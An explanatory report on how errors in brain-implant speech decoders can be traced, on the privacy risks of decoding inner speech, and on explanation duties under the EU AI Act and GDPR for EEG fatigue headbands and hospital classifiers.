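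The 2021 figures come from a review, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), and the 2023 figures from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, which describes a different participant with ALS. T15's first results appeared in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024). On his first day, accuracy reached 99.6 per cent with a 50-word vocabulary, after only half an hour of training data. On the second day, with the full vocabulary, it was 90.2 per cent.

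The best result for 2026, 99.2 per cent, does not describe T15's everyday speech. At home he chooses his own sentences, and he came to prefer mouthing words silently because it tires him less. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3 per cent as completely correct without correction, corrected another 12.9 per cent, and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. The remaining sentences, nearly 8 per cent, were incorrect. At the 96.5 per cent word accuracy of the silent tests, about 68 per cent of sentences of his average length, 10.7 words, would be completely correct if errors were independent. The gap comes partly from the older decoder he used for most of the period, and partly from fatigue and less predictable topics.

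### Finding the stage that failed

Some explanations describe the decoder in general. In the 2024 study, Card and colleagues found that the decoder mostly confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways, as one would expect if it relied on signals for controlling speech muscles. They also found no evidence that the recordings had picked up sound or vibration from T15's voice, which the decoder could have used as a shortcut.

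The intermediate outputs explain a single decoded sentence more usefully than a heatmap does, because anyone can read them. Suppose "I won't take part" comes out as "I want to take part". If the transformer gave the vowel of "want" a higher probability than the vowel of "won't", the transformer made the first mistake, and a language model then added "to" to make the sentence grammatical. If the transformer gave the correct vowel a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, the language models overrode good evidence from the brain.

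Engineers can measure how much the language models changed by counting the edits needed to turn the transformer's phonemes into those of the final sentence. In the second case there are three edits, one for the vowel and two for the sounds of "to". The *Peer Review File* uses this count as an error measure for conversations at home, where nobody has a written copy of what T15 meant. The count is only a rough guide, because many of the language models' changes are improvements, and because it can be zero when the transformer clearly favours the wrong word.

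An investigator who knew the intended sentence could learn more. The table lists what to look for.

| What failed | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| Speech detection | A sentence from a time when the user was not trying to speak |
| Neural decoder | Low probabilities for the intended phonemes |
| Word search | High probabilities for the intended phonemes, but no intended sentence among the 100 candidates |
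| Large language model | The intended sentence among the candidates, ranked below one that fits the phonemes less well |
| Editing or playback | The intended sentence on the screen, followed by a wrong correction or button press |

Sometimes two stages both contribute to an error. If the transformer only slightly favoured "won't", either a more accurate transformer or a weaker preference for common phrases would have prevented the error. For example, the investigator could rerun the sentence without the earlier conversation as context to see whether the error still occurs.

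Speech detection sometimes fails. T15's decoder sometimes produced nonsense sentences while he slept. The *Peer Review File* reports 3,714 sentences from periods when he seemed to be tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 when he was alert. The researchers assumed he was tired or asleep if the eye tracker had not detected his gaze for at least two minutes. But T15 has said he sometimes moves his chair out of the tracker's range, so some of the 3,714 may be things he really said.

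Newer designs could make errors harder to trace. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) presents BIT, which turns neural activity directly into sentences using a large language model trained as part of the decoder. One reason for this design is that when developers train the stages separately, reducing phoneme errors does not always reduce word errors. But without a phoneme stage, investigators have nothing to compare with the final sentence. A second decoder could provide a comparison, such as the one Khanday built in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026), which spells out text without a separate language model. It got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong, and its main fault was misplacing word boundaries, so its output would be a rough guide to what the brain signal supports.

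### Seeing, correcting and stopping the words

T15 can read the decoded sentence, compare it with what he meant, and decide whether to have it spoken. This lets him notice a mistake without an explanation of the decoding, whichever stage failed.

Correcting a sentence is much slower than spotting the mistake. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers developed T15's screen with him over 22 months. At first he had to repeat the whole sentence. Later he could choose from alternative sentences, and then replace single words. Across three versions of the correction screen, the average time he spent on it rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, while the share of sentences he got completely right there went from 40 to 41 to 59 per cent. At his usual speed of 56 words a minute, he could say about 58 more words in 62 seconds.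 Making a correction may be worthwhile for an email, but in a conversation he often leaves a sentence that is close enough.

A mostly correct sentence can still mislead a listener. T15 counts a sentence as mostly correct if at least two-thirds of the words are right. One sentence with that rating was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and a listener couldn't tell from the sentence alone which words might be wrong.

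Displaying uncertainty could help here. In *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a review of the ethics of brain–computer interfaces in elderly care, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that uncertain decoding can lead carers to misjudge what someone needs, and recommend showing the uncertainty on the interface. The published list of changes to T15's system includes no such display. Developers could underline words where the neural decoder and the language models disagreed.

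Seeing the text first also protects the user less than it seems to, because words appear on the screen while T15 is still speaking, and anyone beside him can read them before he rejects them. Some implants skip the text stage. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists a 2025 system that produces a voice in steps of 80 milliseconds. This makes conversation more natural, but the user can correct a wrong word only after others have heard it, as with a slip of the tongue.

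T15 can also switch off speech detection. A separate privacy mode stops the system from saving data, but the decoder keeps working. He operates these controls almost entirely with his eyes. People with ALS can lose control of their eye movements. T15 can use a brain-controlled cursor instead, but it depends on the same electrodes as his speech. If the electrodes failed, he could lose his voice and his means of stopping it at the same time. A carer can take over with an ordinary mouse, but only if they realise that something is wrong.

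Explanations still matter for repairs. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, engineers found a major bug in the speech decoder's background calibration 412 days after the surgery, and accuracy rose as soon as they fixed it. Until then, the participant, T15, could reject bad sentences, but rejecting them could not show that software was partly the cause.

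### Words the user meant to keep private

Checking the text comes too late if the decoder displays something the user only thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in T15 and three other people with implants. They asked participants to imagine saying sentences without trying to move their mouths. When T15 uses silent speech at home, he does try to move his mouth. The decoders got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which was tested in two people.

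These decoders were trained on imagined speech, but a decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined sentences better than chance. In another experiment, two participants silently counted coloured shapes without being told to use words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. The language model for this test allowed only numbers and treated each one independently, so it could not have caused the rise by predicting the next number.

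The decoders could not read freely flowing thoughts. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for instance, the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it reflected what people had thought.

The researchers also found a difference that could keep the two kinds of speech apart. Imagined words produced patterns similar to attempted ones, only weaker, but the average activity also shifted in a consistent direction when people tried to speak. They call this the motor-intent dimension and calculate it from the average activity c in each condition:

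v = (c_attempted − c_imagined) / ‖c_attempted − c_imagined‖

The researchers then removed this direction from the recordings, much as the audit of 63 EEG features erased a feature from a network. Classifiers still told the seven test words apart about as well, but they more often confused an attempted word with the same word imagined. The direction therefore carries information about whether someone is trying to speak, largely separate from what they are saying.

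A decoder can learn to use this difference. Kunz and colleagues trained one to do so by labelling imagined sentences as silence in its training data. It decoded attempted speech as well as before and mostly stayed silent during imagined speech. They tested it only on stored recordings, so nobody knows how well it would work in live use.

People who want to communicate by imagined speech need another safeguard, because their decoder cannot simply ignore imagined speech. One participant unlocked the decoder by imagining the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", and the lock worked in 79 of 80 trials. T15 produced about 400 sentences per day of use. At that rate, one failure in 80 would mean five failures a day, each either releasing private words or blocking intended ones. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7 per cent. Half the test sentences began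 with the phrase, and the researchers had built the language model around that pattern. In daily life, private thoughts would probably far outnumber unlocked sentences, so the lock would need testing over many hours in which the user never imagines the phrase.

### What users say

T15's written answers in the supplement are the most direct evidence of how a user views errors. He usually tries to fix a sentence with one mistake, but marks a sentence incorrect without trying to fix it if it is "completely hot garbage". He attributes the worst failures to the decoder getting the number of phonemes wrong. He also thinks it does worse on very short sentences, where it has less context. He estimated that he could make a sentence fully correct in 30 to 40 per cent of attempts, lower than the 59 per cent in the logs for the latest correction screen.

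In surveys, one man who speaks through a brain implant rated his independence at 4 or 5 out of 5 while using the system, but much lower during setup, which takes a carer about 20 minutes. Three or four times a week he turns off the step in which he rates each sentence, sometimes because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. A system that forced him to confirm every sentence would slow him down in those emergencies.

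The published questions did not cover whether the decoded words feel like the user's own, or who should take the blame for a wrong one. The nearest evidence is his remark that many completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession" with finding exactly the right word. Authorship is a real question with this system because a language model also suggests the replacements when he corrects a word. He may sometimes accept a good-enough suggestion instead of the word he had in mind, though he can type that word on an on-screen keyboard.

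The evidence is limited in other ways too. T15 is one person, and the researchers who asked the questions had built his system. They have not formally collected his carers' views, because their research approval does not cover the carers. Interviews by independent researchers with several users, including people who stopped using an implant, would make the evidence more complete.

### A wrong consent and an insult

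Suppose a doctor asks a patient to join a trial. The patient tries to say "I won't take part", but the synthetic voice says "I want to take part". The doctor has a duty to make sure consent is genuine, and should not rely on a single decoded sentence. Asking the patient to repeat it may not be enough. Software like T15's gives the language model recent sentences as context, so the first error could make the same error more likely the second time. The doctor should ask for a yes or no by another route, such as an eye-controlled button or a letter board.

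If the doctor skips that check, they should be held responsible for the invalid consent, whichever stage of the decoder failed. The developer should also be held responsible if it knew that the software tended to drop negatives and warned no one. It would be unfair to hold the patient to the sentence merely because it appeared on the screen. Even a "correct" rating is weak evidence of consent, since T15 gives these ratings to help improve the decoder. He estimates that he presses the wrong rating button for less than 1 per cent of sentences, but 1 per cent of his total would be about 1,800 sentences.

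An insult that a colleague hears on a video call is harder to judge, because the user may have meant it, the decoder may have made a mistake, or a private thought may have slipped out. A user who reads the sentence and then chooses to play it aloud is responsible for it, much as the sender of an email is. If the software speaks automatically, the user has no chance to stop it, so they should be able to disown the words and be believed. T15's system has an optional filter for bad language, so investigators would also need to know whether it was on.

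To trace either error, they would need:

- the neural data and phoneme probabilities
- the candidate sentences with their scores, and the earlier conversation used as context
- the times at which the text appeared, the user pressed a button and the voice spoke
- the software's settings and an exact copy of the decoder as it was at that moment

The copy is necessary because T15's decoder keeps retraining as he uses it, so the same recording could produce a different sentence an hour later. Storage is not a serious obstacle, because at four bytes per number, the neural data for his average sentence would take about 1.2 megabytes and the phoneme probabilities about 24 kilobytes.

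Even complete records might not settle what the user meant. In 2024, Card and colleagues worked out the intended words of 925 early conversational sentences by asking T15, considering the context and examining the phoneme probabilities. Using those probabilities to check whether the decoder was right is partly circular, because the decoder produces them. In a dispute over an insult, the same probabilities could come from attempted or imagined speech. The motor-intent signal might help distinguish the two, but researchers have measured it with only seven words in controlled experiments, which is far too little evidence to contradict someone's own account.

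The records would also contain much of what a person says in private. In privacy mode, T15's system saves nothing, so nobody could investigate an error made during that time. One compromise would be to keep an encrypted record of the last few minutes, delete it automatically unless the user saves it, and let only the user save or release it. The user could then prove that the decoder made a mistake without giving an employer or a hospital a permanent record of every conversation.

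## Brain decoders and the right to an explanation in European law

A man who speaks through a brain implant can tell when a decoded sentence is wrong because he knows what he meant. A lorry driver whose headband rates him as tired has no such check, nor does a patient whose EEG a classifier labels abnormal, so both depend on other people for an explanation.

In the European Union, two laws largely determine the duties of those who develop or use brain decoders toward the people whose brain data is decoded. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. The AI Act adds duties for certain uses of AI, most of them for systems that it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. If a haulage firm buys brain-monitoring headbands or a hospital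 buys an EEG classifier, the buyer is the deployer and the company that developed the product is the provider.

### Is fatigue an emotion?

Suppose the haulage firm's headband records a driver's EEG, and a decoder turns it into a fatigue score from 0 to 100. The software treats any score above 70 as "tired".

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include cars in the workplace and EEG in biometric data. But the Act's introductory notes exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotions. The Commission gives the example of a system that detects a driver's fatigue and suggests a break. It does not need the safety exception because it does not infer an emotion. The guidelines are not binding,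 and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the line between fatigue and emotion as thin, and boredom is hard to place. The Commission mentions monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition, but a bored driver on an empty motorway may have slow EEG rhythms much like a tired driver's. The manufacturer could test whether its software confuses the two by comparing well-rested drivers on a dull route with sleep-deprived drivers on a demanding one. If the rested drivers scored higher, the software would be measuring something other than fatigue. Calling the output "fatigue" might then not protect the firm, since the Commission already rejects attempts to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

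A probe that found information about stress inside the decoder would be weaker evidence, because the decoder might not use that information. The Act also defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, so a decoder that outputs only a fatigue score probably isn't one.

The firm would be in more trouble if it added a stress score. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and does not extend them to general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, and a firm that relies on it cannot use the data for anything else, such as calculating bonuses.

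### From a warning in the cab to a decision about shifts

A headband that only sounds an alarm in the cab is probably not high-risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines do not count detecting purely physical states, such as fatigue, as a high-risk biometric use.

That changes if a dispatcher uses the scores to decide who drives at night. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes monitoring workers' performance and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a system can be high-risk if it materially influences such decisions, even if a person makes the final one. If the manufacturer sold the headband only as an alarm and the firm began using it to allocate shifts, the firm could also take on the provider's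 duties.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems operated and identify risks. A log of times, scores and software versions might be enough for this, but an engineer would need the EEG to check whether a score of 74 was right. Recording four channels for an eight-hour shift, with 250 measurements a second per channel and two bytes per measurement, would take up only about 58 megabytes. However, the recordings could reveal a driver's identity or health. The firm could limit this risk by keeping only the minutes around each "tired" score.

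Article 13 of the AI Act requires a provider's instructions to deployers to include the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*). The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without offering heatmaps. The system must still be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

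An accuracy figure alone would not achieve that. Suppose the headband flags 90 per cent of the hours when drivers are tired and 5 per cent of the hours when they are alert. If drivers are tired for 20 hours in every 1,000, the headband will correctly flag 18 hours and wrongly flag 49, so only 27 per cent of its flags will be right. A dispatcher who knew only the 90 per cent figure would trust each flag far too much.

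Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or stop it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the firm to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dispatcher who could see that a score was wrong but could not give the driver the shift back would not meet this requirement.

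Article 26 also requires the firm to tell drivers and their representatives about the system before using it, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the headband poses a risk, the firm must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Member states can pass laws that protect workers further.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

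### A right that may not work yet

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

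A driver who loses well-paid night shifts would have a good case for such an explanation, but possibly not in December 2026. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The driver could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The firm could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

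The firm could also rely on the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every headband now in use would qualify. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, so a driver might have no right to an explanation even after December 2027. The emotion ban still applies to older systems, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

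### Reasons for an automated decision

The GDPR, which already applies, may help the driver more. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the software itself removed drivers from night shifts, the firm would have to tell them about the logic involved. If the firm relied on a contract or consent, it would also have to let them put their case to a person and contest the decision.

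In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, the scoring company told the customer it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court had found this explanation insufficient.

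The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result. Giving them the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

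The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful, not just plausible.

A simple decoder could easily provide the kind of explanation that the court suggests. Suppose the fatigue score is:

score = 50 + 8 × slow activity

If the driver's slow activity measures 3, the score is 74. If it had measured 2.5, the score would have been 70, which does not count as "tired". The firm could tell the driver that one-sixth less slow activity would have changed the result.

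A foundation model has no formula this short. The manufacturer could gradually reduce the slow activity in the recording, rerun the model each time, and report how much reduction brought the score to 70. But the edited recordings might differ from anything in the model's training data, as recordings with zeroed electrodes do. The driver also could not do much with the answer. A more useful explanation would be that the score would have been 58 without the ten minutes when an electrode was loose, because that would give the driver a reason to contest it.

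An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose more, including the customer's data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let the customer check these, the company would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after. A logistic regression on five EEG band powers could meet most of these demands. The "formula" for the smallest LaBraM would contain 5.8 million parameters, which would explain nothing to a driver.

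The court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret, as the manufacturer might claim for its decoder. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The firm could avoid Article 22 by having a dispatcher make each decision, but only if the dispatcher exercises real judgment. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The firm would therefore not avoid Article 22 if the dispatcher always followed the headband.

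The firm has another reason to involve a person in the decision. If fatigue scores count as health data, the GDPR allows a fully automated decision only with the driver's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis at work, since a driver who fears losing their job cannot freely refuse.

But if a dispatcher genuinely weighs the score, the driver loses the GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 86 could fill that gap, because it covers decisions that people base on a system's output. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may still have limited effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems.

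### The hospital's classifier

Suppose the driver's doctor then orders an EEG, and the hospital's classifier labels the recording abnormal. A neurologist reads the recording and diagnoses epilepsy, and the driver is no longer allowed to drive lorries. Losing the licence to drive lorries affects the driver more than losing night shifts, but the right to an explanation is less certain.

Diagnostic software is a medical device, and most AI in medical devices is high-risk because of product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

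Annex III may offer a way around this, since it includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including their health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) gives the example of software that uses patients' gait to classify their disease as early or advanced. The Commission has also described EEG as biometric data, so the same reasoning could cover a classifier that uses EEG to distinguish patients with epilepsy from those without it.

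A hospital could answer that its classifier only labels stretches of a recording and leaves the diagnosis to the neurologist. It could also argue that this reading would bring in much of medical AI, including software that reads heart recordings, although lawmakers dealt with medical devices separately. The patient would also be unwise to rely on the argument because the Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026 and courts do not have to follow its interpretation.

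The GDPR's rules on automated decisions usually won't help either, because a neurologist makes the diagnosis. They might apply if the neurologist's review were a formality, like that of the sleep scorer who accepted nearly all the model's suggestions. A hospital that wants to show its neurologists really decide should record how often they overrule the classifier, especially when it later proves wrong, because a low overall rate could simply mean that the classifier is usually right.

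The patient can, however, ask for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, including the EEG recording. A second neurologist could then read the recording without seeing the classifier's label. This would usually be more useful for contesting a diagnosis than an explanation of the classifier.

The hospital may also have to tell patients that it uses the classifier. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to the European Commission's page on the transparency rules. The Act defines biometric categorisation as any sorting of people by biometric data, unless it is a technically necessary part of another service. An EEG classifier could fit this definition, as could a headband that sorts drivers into "tired" and "alert".

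From 2 August 2028, the software company must provide the hospital with logs, instructions and a design that allows oversight. Some of these duties may be lighter by then. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which duties it will limit because product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

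| Who owes it | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage firm | Drivers | No inference of emotions, outside the narrow exceptions | Since February 2025 |
| Haulage firm | Driver | An explanation of a fully automated decision | Now, under the GDPR |
| Haulage firm | Driver | An explanation of a decision based on the score (Article 86) | Since August 2026 on paper, but possibly not enforceable |
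| Headband manufacturer | Haulage firm | Logging, instructions and a design that allows oversight | December 2027, if high-risk |
| Haulage firm | Drivers and their representatives | Advance notice and competent oversight | December 2027, if high-risk |
| Hospital | Patient | A copy of the EEG recording | Now, under the GDPR |
| Hospital | Patient | An explanation under Article 86 | Only if the classifier falls under Annex III |
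| Software company | Hospital | Logging, instructions and a design that allows oversight | August 2028 |

The dates for high-risk duties apply to new systems. Older ones may be exempt under Article 111.

### Would a heatmap be enough?

The table compares a heatmap, a feature audit and a validation report on a model's accuracy with the wording of each duty.

| Duty | Heatmap | Feature audit | Validation report |
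|---|---|---|---|
| Record how the system operated (Article 12) | No | No | No |
| Give deployers its accuracy and limits (Article 13) | No | Partly, if it reveals a shortcut | Largely, if it covers the intended users and conditions |
| Enable oversight (Article 14) | Only if it helps people catch errors | Partly, as background for training overseers | Partly, by showing when to be careful |
| Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | At most one element | No | No |
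| Explain the procedure actually applied (GDPR) | Partly, if faithful | Only in general terms | No |

A heatmap describes a single output, which is only part of an individual decision. It might show the driver that the forehead electrodes raised the score, but not that a score above 70 meant "tired" or that the dispatcher moved anyone with six such scores in a month to day shifts. A short letter could explain both rules, describe what else the dispatcher considered, and state that only about a quarter of the headband's flags are correct.

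Whether such a letter would satisfy Article 86 depends on what counts as "the main elements of the decision". On a narrow reading, the firm has to explain how it used the score, but not how the decoder produced it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the letter would also need to explain the decoder, because a driver who does not know what produced the score can challenge the dispatcher's rule but not the score itself. The Court of Justice's reasoning about credit scores supports this broader reading, although it concerned the GDPR.

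If the firm included a heatmap in the letter, it would need to check that particular map, because an unfaithful one would give the driver a false account of the procedure. The driver might then waste an appeal on the wrong electrode. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the website of Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

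A validation report can also mislead if the test conditions were too easy, as with the fist decoder that probably relied on eye movements. A report on the headband should therefore include tests on drivers who are bored but rested, and on drivers whose electrodes have slipped. In a review of closed-loop devices, Schopp and colleagues link the demand for explainable medical AI to Article 13. In the team's separate interview study, 11 of the 20 clinicians were most concerned about a device's output, including its safety and benefit to patients. A validation report addresses these concerns more directly than a heatmap does.

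### Rules for the whole chain

The haulage firm has to explain the score to the driver, but it probably knows less about the decoder than anyone else involved. One company may have pretrained the foundation model on hospital recordings, a second may have adapted it to detect fatigue, and a third may run it on its own servers. If the decoder learned a shortcut from the pretraining data, nobody at the firm could find it.

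The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues that protecting individuals' data is not enough. In a statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group says governments should also address what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures. These include the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect brain data and reuse them in new products.

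The group argues for treating these systems differently from ordinary digital ones because they may infer mental states that a person has not expressed, adapt to that person, and influence the person's thinking through continuous feedback. The group compares the systems' potential to that of large language models. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future abilities.

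The headband example supports the group's case, because rules for the haulage firm alone would not give the firm the information the driver needs. But broader rules would still have to name a responsible company at each stage, since an infrastructure cannot answer a complaint. For example, they could require each supplier to pass on its test results, keep a copy of every model version, and answer a deployer's questions within a fixed time.

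UNESCO's member states adopted a similarly broad recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. A firm that used the headband to rank its drivers would go against the recommendation even if the AI Act allowed the ranking. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2024 transparency principles, issued with the Canadian and British regulators, cover only medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators want manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. Neither text is binding, so neither gives a driver or a patient an enforceable right to the reasons for a particular decision.
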